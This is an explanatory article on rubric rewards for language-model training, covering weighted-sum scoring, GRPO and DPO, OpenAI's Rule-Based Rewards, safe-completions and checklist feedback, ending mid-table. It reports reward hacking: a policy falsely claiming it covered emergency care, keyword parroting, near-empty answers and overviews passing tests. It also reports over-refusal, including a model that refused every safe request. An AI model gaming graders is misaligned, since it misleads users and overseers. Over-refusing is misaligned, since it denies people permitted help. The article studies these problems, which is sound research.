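# Rubric rewards beyond safety: from grading policy compliance to training on tasks without checkable answers

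## What is a rubric reward?

A rubric reward is a score used to train a language model. Someone writes a rubric, a list of separate criteria for what a good answer to a question should contain. A language model, called the grader, checks each answer against the rubric, and its verdicts are combined into a single score. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an examiner's private sense of quality into standards that other examiners can apply.

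OpenAI built early graders of this kind to make its models follow written safety rules. From 2025, researchers used similar rubrics to train models to follow instructions, answer medical and scientific questions, and write. The practice has since reached large commercial models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that these reports often document this only in part.

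### Rewards with and without an exact check

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the system that chooses actions. Here it is the language model being trained, as distinct from a safety policy, which is a written set of rules. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward is a number that scores the answer. The number usually covers the whole answer, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains. An answer of several hundred words may receive a single 0.6, with no indication of which sentences helped or hurt.

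For some tasks, a program can compute the reward exactly. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs, so a function for Fibonacci numbers has to return 55 for the tenth. These are called verifiable rewards, and they drove the training of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

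Lambert contrasts these with a prompt that asks for an explanation of opportunity cost. A decent answer might say that an hour of study costs you the wages you could have earned in that hour. Another might discuss land or a government budget. There is no string to match, and a script that searched for the word "wages" would fail some good answers and pass some bad ones. Medical advice has the same problem with higher stakes, since two sound answers to a worried parent may share almost no wording, and an answer with every fact right can still omit an essential warning. Tasks without a reliable automatic check are called non-verifiable tasks, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts open-ended reasoning and long-form writing in this class.

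The established way to get a reward for tasks without checkable answers is a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a model on many such choices until it gives the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the policy against those scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the original ChatGPT. It takes a lot of comparisons. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, OpenAI drew them from some 33,000 prompts. The scores also come without reasons, so nobody can tell whether an answer scored 0.8 for being right or for being long. This matters in practice because reward models tend to pick up on superficial features. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who did the comparing.

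A rubric is somewhere between the script and the reward model. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get "nearly-verifiable criteria" for prompts without verifiable answers, and reprints one with ten criteria for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One criterion requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which anybody can count, but another requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which is much harder to verify. This rubric is specific to its prompt and useless for any other request. The alternative is one fixed list for all prompts, with items like "the response is concise".

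### The weighted sum

The usual way to turn a rubric into a reward is a weighted average of the grader's verdicts:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the policy's answer, and k is the number of criteria in the rubric. The verdict c_j(x,y) is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not. The weight w_j sets how much that criterion counts. With positive weights, dividing by their total keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty produce comparable scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest version, with all weights equal, so the reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets.

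The formula assumes a checklist, which is a rubric made up entirely of yes/no questions. Chen and colleagues contrast this with rubrics that score each dimension of quality on a scale. The formula is also only one choice of aggregation, the rule that combines separate verdicts into one reward. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole list and asking for a single overall score.

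A verifiable reward is a rubric reward with a single criterion. Set k = 1 and w_1 = 1, and let c_1 be the comparison with 77. The fraction then reduces to c_1, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues use this to present rubric rewards as a generalization of verifiable ones. The algebra is right, but it doesn't cover how each criterion is scored. In the prime-number problem, a program computes c_1 by exact comparison. In a rubric, c_j is usually a language model's judgment of a piece of prose, and that judgment can be wrong.

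This worked example uses an invented prompt in which a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever. The weights are those Gunjal and colleagues assigned to four grades of criterion.

| Criterion | Grade | Weight | Answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| States when to seek emergency care | Essential | 1.0 | met |
| Bases the dose of fever medicine on the child's weight | Important | 0.7 | met |
| Suggests fluids and rest | Optional | 0.3 | not met |
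| Avoids recommending aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 | not met |

Answer A meets the first two criteria, so it earns 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 out of a possible 2.9, a reward of 0.59. The last row is a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid, but it is worded positively ("avoids recommending aspirin"), so an answer earns the 0.9 only if it avoids the mistake. Answer A told the parent to give aspirin, which doctors advise against for young children because of a rare and dangerous reaction. Without the aspirin recommendation, it would have scored 2.6/2.9, or 0.90.

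So an answer with a harmful recommendation in it still gets more than half marks. A weighted average lets strengths offset faults, even when the fault is missing an Essential criterion. In their instructions to the model that wrote their rubrics, which Lambert reprints, Gunjal and colleagues define an Essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response". Yet an answer that skips the emergency signs and meets the other three criteria scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66, well above answer A. A designer who wants to make a criterion mandatory has to add that requirement to the formula.

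### How a score changes the policy

The reward is only a number until an algorithm uses it to adjust the policy. Three algorithms turn up throughout the research on rubrics.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called the value model or critic, alongside the policy to predict the reward an answer will receive. When the actual reward is higher than predicted, PPO makes the words of that answer more likely, and when it is lower, less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update by no longer pushing a word's probability once it has moved a set distance in the intended direction. The critic makes training more demanding because it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

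Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, doesn't use a critic. DeepSeek introduced it for training on mathematics, and Gunjal and colleagues used it with their rubrics. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the parent, and Answer A scores 0.59. A second answer covers everything except fluids and scores 0.90. The other two don't recommend aspirin, but they also leave out emergency signs and dosing, and only one suggests fluids, so they score 0.41 and 0.31. The average is 0.55. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and, in its standard form, divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Training then pushes the policy strongly toward the 0.90 answer and away from the two lowest-scoring ones. It also pushes the policy slightly toward Answer A, even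 though that answer recommends aspirin, because its score is above the group's average.

Training therefore depends on how each answer scores relative to the others for the same prompt, and if they all score the same, the prompt produces no learning signal. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens often enough that many developers, Lambert reports, keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A rubric gives partial credit, so ties should be rarer, but it requires more grading. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, and their medical rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Checking each criterion separately takes about 120 verdicts per prompt, so a model does the grading instead of a physician.

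Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a critic nor fresh answers during training. It starts from a fixed collection of pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and adjusts the policy to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. No reward enters the calculation directly, but Shan and Shao point out that a rubric can still supply the pairs if the higher-scoring of two answers is labeled the better one. Basic DPO then discards the size of the gap between the scores, so a pair scoring 0.90 and 0.31 counts the same as a pair scoring 0.60 and 0.59. The answers may also come from an older version of the policy or from another model entirely, in which case training doesn't correct the mistakes the policy makes now. Lambert gives this as a main suspected reason why DPO may reach a lower peak performance than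 methods that keep sampling new answers.

### Reward hacking

Each of these rewards is a proxy for something developers care about more. Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward but moves the answers away from the quality the reward was meant to measure.

A policy could exploit the fever rubric with a single sentence. Suppose it happens to end an answer with "I have also covered when to seek emergency care" without having done so, and the grader gives it credit. With that sentence added, the thinnest of the four answers above would rise from 0.31 to 0.66 and overtake answer A. GRPO would then make the sentence more likely, and after enough rounds the policy might write it every time. The parent would still not know when to go to hospital. The policy doesn't need to intend to cheat, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores well. Shan and Shao list this kind of parroting of a rubric's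 keywords among the standard forms of hacking, along with padding an answer so that it looks complete.

Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward improves at what the reward measures, even on new prompts, but the reward is an inaccurate measure of answer quality. Typically, the training score climbs steadily while the real quality of the answers rises for a while and then declines, and the two phases look identical from the training score alone. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful than before.

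A common way to limit reward exploitation is to penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and algorithms such as PPO and GRPO can include this penalty. Lambert notes that many developers who trained reasoning models on verifiable rewards removed it, partly because those rewards are harder to exploit. Persuasive writing can sometimes mislead a grader that reads prose, though it can't make a wrong numerical answer correct. Even a perfect grader checks only the criteria that someone included in the rubric.

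OpenAI's safety graders checked fairly narrow criteria, such as whether an answer contains a short apology, which most readers would agree on. It is harder to write criteria for whether an explanation is clear, a story is good, or medical advice is complete, and harder to grade answers against them. Developers have also used similar graders to judge open-ended qualities like these.

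## How did the graders built for safety compliance work?

People graded answers against written safety rules before language models did. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions and can quote evidence from a web search. DeepMind broke good behavior into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater received one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether Sparrow did. DeepMind used these verdicts to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation. A separate reward model estimated how much people would like a reply.

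Two raters judging the same conversation agreed more on whether it broke any specific harm rule (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on whether it broke a single catch-all rule against harmful statements (0.37). A classifier that checked the rules one by one also spotted violations better than a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier, even with only half the training data. But in at least 19 of 566 conversations, raters who probed the catch-all rule found harms that none of the specific rules covered.

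During reinforcement learning, DeepMind averaged the rule scores and added the result to the preference score, after putting both on a common scale. When Sparrow had to pick one of eight candidate replies to show a user, DeepMind instead multiplied a preference term by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply followed each rule. A single likely violation lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. If a reply has a 0.01 probability of following one of the 23 rules and is certain to follow the rest, the ordinary average is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82. That is still a mild penalty if the broken rule is the one against threats.

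With both stages in place, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. Sparrow improved little on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being.

Three months later, Anthropic replaced human safety judgments with a language model's in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote 16 broad principles for the model to apply. For each comparison, the model saw a harmful prompt, two candidate answers and one principle drawn at random, and picked the answer that better fit the principle. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with human comparisons about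 helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that reward model to train the policy. It did this partly to get rid of evasive answers, which crowdworkers had rewarded in its earlier work.

The trained model was less harmful and rarely evasive, but too much training led to reward hacking. The model became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

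OpenAI wanted tighter control than this. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) object that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. A company that runs a chatbot needs to specify which requests to refuse and in what tone. OpenAI had already moved in this direction with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a GPT-4 classifier used a human-written rubric to sort each answer into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. The model being trained got extra reward for refusing harmful prompts and for not refusing safe ones.

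### From written rules to yes/no questions

Rule-Based Rewards are the developed version of this grader. They start from two documents, a content policy and a behavior policy. The content policy sorts requests by subject and category, and in OpenAI's experiments it covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behavior policy assigns each category one of three response types.

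| Response type | Example of a request | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Write a malware program | A brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added |
| Soft refusal | A person in distress asks about methods of suicide | An apology that acknowledges the person's state, gentle encouragement to seek help, and no methods |
| Comply | Label a text as hateful or not | A full answer |

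Some Comply categories closely resemble forbidden ones. For example, a moderator may need a model to label a hateful post, but a model trained only to avoid hateful text might refuse. OpenAI included such requests to counter over-refusal.

Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology. They therefore split the rules into 21 propositions, which are yes/no statements about an answer, instead of giving a model both documents and asking it to rate each answer. Examples are "contains a short apology", "expresses an unambiguous statement of inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language". Whether a "yes" is good depends on the response type. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but counts as a flaw in a hard refusal.

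The grader read the prompt, the answer, a description of the relevant rules and a few examples, and could answer only "yes" or "no". OpenAI used the probability the grader assigned to each word, so a score could be 0.9 or 0.6, whereas an ordinary checklist allows only 1 or 0. The grader was a model trained to be helpful but not trained for safety, because it labeled disallowed content more precisely than a safety-trained model did.

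Researchers labeled 518 answers by hand, proposition by proposition, and revised the grader's instructions wherever it disagreed with their labels. On this labeled set, the largest grader averaged 93.6 percent accuracy, and smaller graders did worse. The largest grader's accuracy ranged from 99.6 percent on threatening language down to 82.9 percent on whether an answer fully complies with the request. Full compliance requires the answer to be complete and accurate, so judging it is much closer to judging general quality than to checking for an apology.

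### Grading one refusal

Combinations of the propositions also define five classes: ideal, acceptable with stylistic flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. OpenAI calculated each class's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions, then rescaled the results so that the five add up to 1.

Take a request for malware, which calls for a hard refusal. The policy answers, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. You should be ashamed of asking." Suppose the grader gives a probability of 0.95 that this contains an apology, 0.98 that it states an inability to comply, 0.90 that it is judgmental, and 0.01 that it contains disallowed content. A simplified version with only these four propositions and three of the classes is enough to show the calculation. An ideal answer has the apology and the refusal, and has neither judgment nor disallowed content:

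$$0.95 \times 0.98 \times (1-0.90) \times (1-0.01) = 0.092$$

An unacceptable answer is judgmental but free of disallowed content, so that class gets 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The disallowed class gets 0.01. Dividing each class's number by the three-class total of 0.993 gives probabilities of 0.093 for ideal, 0.897 for unacceptable and 0.010 for disallowed.

Mu and colleagues tried fixing the weights at 1 for the ideal class, −1/3 for the unacceptable class and −1 for the disallowed class. With those weights, the refusal scores 0.093 − 0.299 − 0.010 = −0.22. Removing its second sentence might lower the probability of judgmental language to 0.02, which would raise the score to 0.95. An answer that supplied the malware would score about −1.

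The multiplication lets one bad trait pull down the whole grade. The scolding refusal is right on three of the four propositions, so an equally weighted checklist would give it 0.75. Here it scores below zero, because an answer that is almost certainly judgmental can't be ideal, even with a good apology.

### Fitting the weights

In its main experiments OpenAI didn't choose the weights by hand. The total reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

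$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. Each φ_i is a feature, either the probability of a proposition or of a class, and w_i is its weight, which can be negative. For hard refusals there are 20 features, one for each of 15 propositions and the five classes.

The weights come from ranked examples. OpenAI collected about 6,700 safety-related prompts and had a model write four answers of known quality to each. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as judgmental language, and one answer with disallowed content. The written rules already determine the ranking, so people didn't have to label these answers. The weights then minimize a hinge loss:

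$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\bigr)$$

D is the set of all pairs in which the rules rank answer y_a above answer y_b. A pair adds nothing to the loss if y_a scores at least 1 point higher than y_b. Otherwise, it adds the amount by which y_a's lead falls short of 1 point.

The malware example shows why the fitting is necessary. A reward model without safety examples may well score the malware highest, so suppose it gives 0.2 to the plain refusal, 0.6 to the scolding one and 1.5 to the malware. Adding the rule scores from above gives totals of 1.15, 0.38 and 0.50. The plain refusal ranks first, but the malware still outscores the scolding refusal, and that pair adds 1 + 0.50 − 0.38 = 1.12 to the loss. Multiplying the rule weights by 2.5 changes the totals to about 2.6, 0.05 and −1.0. The loss is then zero because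 the order is right and every gap is at least 1.

Beyond that point, increasing the weights does not lower the loss, and OpenAI also mildly penalized large weights. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, was to make the rules strong enough to enforce the safety preferences while otherwise preserving the reward model's signal on things like writing style. When researchers set the weights by hand and multiplied them by ten, the policy was about as safe as one trained on human safety data, but it refused safe requests more often than with fitted weights.

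Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and around 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate. With the largest grader, the fitted reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 0.3 percent of held-out comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5 percent for requests that deserve an answer. OpenAI then trained the policy against the total reward with PPO.

### Safety against over-refusal

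OpenAI compared three versions of a model roughly the size of GPT-4. One had only helpfulness training, another also learned from answers that experienced annotators had rated for safety, and the third learned from Rule-Based Rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the models' responses to 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal, without knowing which model had written each response.

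| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it drops when either is low. The model trained on human safety data produced no disallowed content in this test, but it refused about 15 percent of safe requests. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards scored 2.7 points lower on safety and 12.3 points higher on compliance. F1 weights both kinds of failure equally, but a developer who would accept many needless refusals to avoid one dangerous answer could reasonably prefer the human-data model.

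The F1 lead over helpfulness-only training is only 1.3 points, and the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the gap could be chance. A larger test separates the models better. OpenAI took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and had Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, check the answers. It rated as safe 85.7 percent of the answers from the helpfulness-only model, 95.2 percent from the Rule-Based Rewards model and 98.8 percent from the human-data model. OpenAI tested for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The Rule-Based Rewards model refused 0.5 percent of these questions and the human-data model 4.5 percent. The rules also did little damage to general ability, as scores on four standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the helpfulness-only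 model.

OpenAI's automated evaluation, on more than 1,300 prompts, is weaker evidence because it reused the propositions from training. The prompts were new, and yes/no verdicts replaced the weighted features. But if the grader missed a kind of insult during training, the policy could learn to use it, and the evaluation would miss it too. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated errors are possible and offer the human and outside checks partly for that reason. The automated F1 scores ranked the three models in the same order as the human ratings, with 94.4 for Rule-Based Rewards, 92.1 for helpfulness only and 91.1 for human data.

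### The model that refused everything

The human-data model in that comparison was OpenAI's second attempt. The first got a perfect safety score because it refused every safe request in the evaluation set.

The cause was an imbalance in the comparisons. Annotators had collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. This produced plenty of highly rated refusals for harmful prompts. The reward model also needed examples of low-rated refusals for safe prompts, but the instructions asked only for "diverse" answers and didn't say how often to include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a bad refusal among their answers, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

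The reward model trained on this data scored needless refusals of safe prompts almost as high as helpful answers, so the policy could easily collect reward by refusing any prompt. The safety comparisons caused this even though they made up only 1 percent of the reward model's data. OpenAI discovered the problem only after a full round of reinforcement learning. To fix it, researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained the reward model again.

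Mu and colleagues argue that Rule-Based Rewards avoid this failure because they apply the rules directly instead of through a set of comparisons. If the policy refuses a safe request during training, the grader detects the refusal and the reward drops at once. When they added the rules to the corrected human-data reward model, a medium-sized policy's refusal rate on safe requests fell by about 16 percentage points. The argument holds for behavior that a proposition describes. A missing proposition would leave a gap similar to the omission that made the first annotators' instructions fail, though researchers could fill it without collecting new human ratings.

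Human ratings had other problems. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators rating answers to people in crisis favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. A rule can exclude this, and one of the propositions for soft refusals is that the answer provides no such resources.

### Why essays are harder

Mu and colleagues warn that the method is less suited to more subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay, because the rules are harder to define. A refusal is good if it apologizes, declines and stops, but an essay could satisfy any similar list and still be dull.

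The researchers propose using rules to enforce requirements that are easy to state, such as a ban on slang, and a reward model trained on human preferences to judge qualities like overall coherence. Their safety training already combines the two on requests that deserve an answer, where the rules discourage refusals and the reward model encourages a good answer. When they removed the reward model's score from the safety prompts, over-refusals rose slightly. This result modestly supports the combination, but only for safety prompts. The paper leaves essays and other complex tasks to future work, while OpenAI suggests that rules could also shape a model's personality or the format of its answers.

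### Safe-completions: multiplying instead of adding

Under the behavior policy, whether the model should refuse depends on the request. In August 2025, OpenAI moved away from this in the safety training for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem using two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The earlier model o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although the information would have been equally dangerous in either case. Answers to many questions in biology and computer security also have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the wording of the question doesn't reveal which one the user has in mind.

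Safe-completion training grades the answer instead. One grader gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1. An answer that fully follows the safety policy gets 1, a severe or clear violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

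$$r = h \cdot s$$

The following invented scores compare the product with a simple average of h and s, which is a sum with equal weights.

| Answer to a dangerous request | h | s | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

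Averaging the safety and helpfulness scores gives complete instructions for something dangerous half marks, almost as much as a bare refusal. Multiplying the scores gives those instructions nothing, however helpful they are. Rule-Based Rewards handled the same problem by making the safety weights large enough to outweigh the helpfulness score. That works on the examples used to fit the weights, but an unusually high helpfulness score on a new answer could still outweigh safety. Multiplying needs no such fitting. It also discourages blanket refusal, since an answer has to be somewhat useful to earn much reward.

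OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the safety score as a constraint, within which the model should be as helpful as possible. The formula is looser than that, because only a safety score of exactly 0 rules out an answer. Above 0, helpfulness and safety still trade off. In the last row of the table, a detailed answer with a minor violation scores higher than a completely safe refusal with good alternatives. A refusal with an h of 0 would earn the same zero as dangerous instructions, so training would not favor it over them. This is unlikely to happen, because a refusal that gives its reasons earns some credit for indirect helpfulness.

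Some safety training still adds scores together. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses separate rewards for safety and compliance, in the style of Rule-Based Rewards, but sets the whole reward to zero if the model invents a safety rule and claims to have looked it up. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents, adds a penalty to its rubric score when the model leaves out its reasoning.

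To test safe-completions, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained one on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that difference comes from the scale, which gives flat refusals the lowest score and gives higher scores to the alternatives and safety advice that the new training rewards.

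Human reviewers provide a better check because they didn't see OpenAI's safety policy. They compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's, but these two models differ in much more than their safety training.

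None of these comparisons isolates the effect of multiplying the scores, because OpenAI also trained the safe-completion model, before reinforcement learning, on a new kind of example answer that gave partial help or redirected the user. OpenAI didn't report results for a model trained on the same examples but with the two scores added instead of multiplied.

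## How were checklists and rubrics used to train instruction following and writing?

Instruction following was a natural next use for these graders, because a detailed request already contains many of its own criteria. For example, a request for a 200-word product description that mentions the warranty and has no exclamation marks is almost a rubric already, and a program can check parts of it. The benchmark IFEval uses only requirements that a script can check. It has 25 types of constraint, on things like length, keywords and format.

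Training on such scripts alone can make answers worse, though. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained small open models with a reward equal to the share of constraints that a program confirmed were met. Averaged over five setups, the models' score for meeting constraints on a similar benchmark, IFBench, rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, but the quality of their answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Leading models can also pass these tests with empty answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantial explanation when the prompt contained only the question, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed.

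### Checklists from failed answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, July 2025) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), a method that uses a separate checklist for every request, covering both the constraints and the substance. Almost every criterion is therefore new, unlike Sparrow's 23 rules and OpenAI's 21 propositions, which stayed the same from one prompt to the next.

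The researchers count an answer as acceptable only if every item gets a yes. They wanted each item to be objective and to cover a single aspect of quality, so that the grader would make fewer mistakes. Earlier work had found that rewarding a bad answer by mistake often harms reinforcement learning more than failing to reward a good one. As Shan and Shao point out, this kind of checklist divides the standard into separate criteria but doesn't divide the text, so the grader still reads the whole answer for each criterion.

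Viswanathan and colleagues tried two ways of generating checklists. The first was to show a language model the request and ask for a checklist, but the result may just repeat the request in pieces. They therefore also tried starting from answers. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters produced answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then read them, wrote a checklist of the ways they could fail, and gave each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist covers whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

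The researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 requests. They preferred the one drawn from candidate answers in 56 percent of cases and the direct one in 38 percent. The biggest difference was in whether each item covered only one thing, where the candidate-based checklists scored 90 and the direct ones 68. GPT-4o judged 500 requests and also preferred the candidate-based checklists overall, but it rated them slightly less comprehensive, while the researchers had rated them more comprehensive. So it is unclear whether reading failed answers uncovers more requirements or just produces cleaner questions.

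### From checklist scores to preference pairs

For training, the researchers generated candidate-based checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request, and the 72-billion-parameter model graded them. Although the criteria are yes/no questions, the grader scored each one from 0 to 100. Scores varied between attempts, so the researchers averaged 25 samples for each criterion. As a result, grading took by far the most computation of any step.

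Language models are poor at questions like whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For such criteria, a model also wrote a short checking program. Its instructions were to write code only for requirements of syntax or format that a simple function can verify exactly, and to leave everything else to the grader. Where a program exists, it supplies half of the criterion's score:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25} g_{ij} + p_j\right)$$

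Here g_ij is the grader's i-th score for criterion j, and p_j is the program's result, either 0 or 100. If a criterion has no program, s_j is the average of the grader's scores. The answer's total score is the average of the s_j, weighted by each criterion's importance.

Suppose an answer to the "dense" request contains the word but is clumsy. The grader's scores for the first criterion average 90 and the program returns 100, so that criterion scores 95. The second criterion has no program, so its score is the grader's average of 60. The weighted average is (100 × 95 + 75 × 60) / 175 = 80.

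The two checks can compensate for each other. One request in the paper was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One answer was correct, and the other was a jumble of fragments from several languages. The program passed both. The grader, using the checklist, gave the correct answer 95.2 and the jumble 0. When the same model graded the answers without a checklist, it gave both 100.

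The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs whose two answers differed most on any one criterion, labeled the higher-scoring answer as the better one, and trained the policy with DPO. Despite the name, this is offline preference training, so it did not involve grading new answers from the policy as it changed. Selecting pairs by the difference in total score worked about as well, but results collapsed when the researchers discarded 90 percent of the pairs.

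### Overviews in place of answers

In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview can mention every item on a checklist without providing any of them, much like the empty claim in the fever example. Offline training doesn't prevent this, because DPO makes overviews more likely if they were ranked above real answers in the stored pairs.

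Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding one universal criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The criterion is that the answer addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. For example, suppose an overview scores 85 and a real answer scores 80 on a checklist with a total weight of 175, like the "dense" one. Without the universal criterion, the overview wins. If the overview scores 10 on that criterion and the real answer scores 95, the weighted averages become 58 and 85, and the real answer wins.

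This returned to the fixed rules of the safety graders, and the researchers cite Sparrow and Constitutional AI as precedents. The criterion also combines relevance and tone, which breaks their own rule that an item should cover one aspect. They don't report how often overviews appeared before or after they added it.

### Checklists against reward models

For the main comparison, the researchers ran the same DPO training but used existing reward models to pick the better answer. One was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which then ranked fourth on a leading reward-model benchmark. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after each kind of training. The FollowBench score is the share of answers that met every constraint.

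| Benchmark | Who grades it | Before | Skywork | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | Program | 72.5 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, loose | Program | 75.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | Language model | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | Mostly a language model | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | Language model | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | Language model | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

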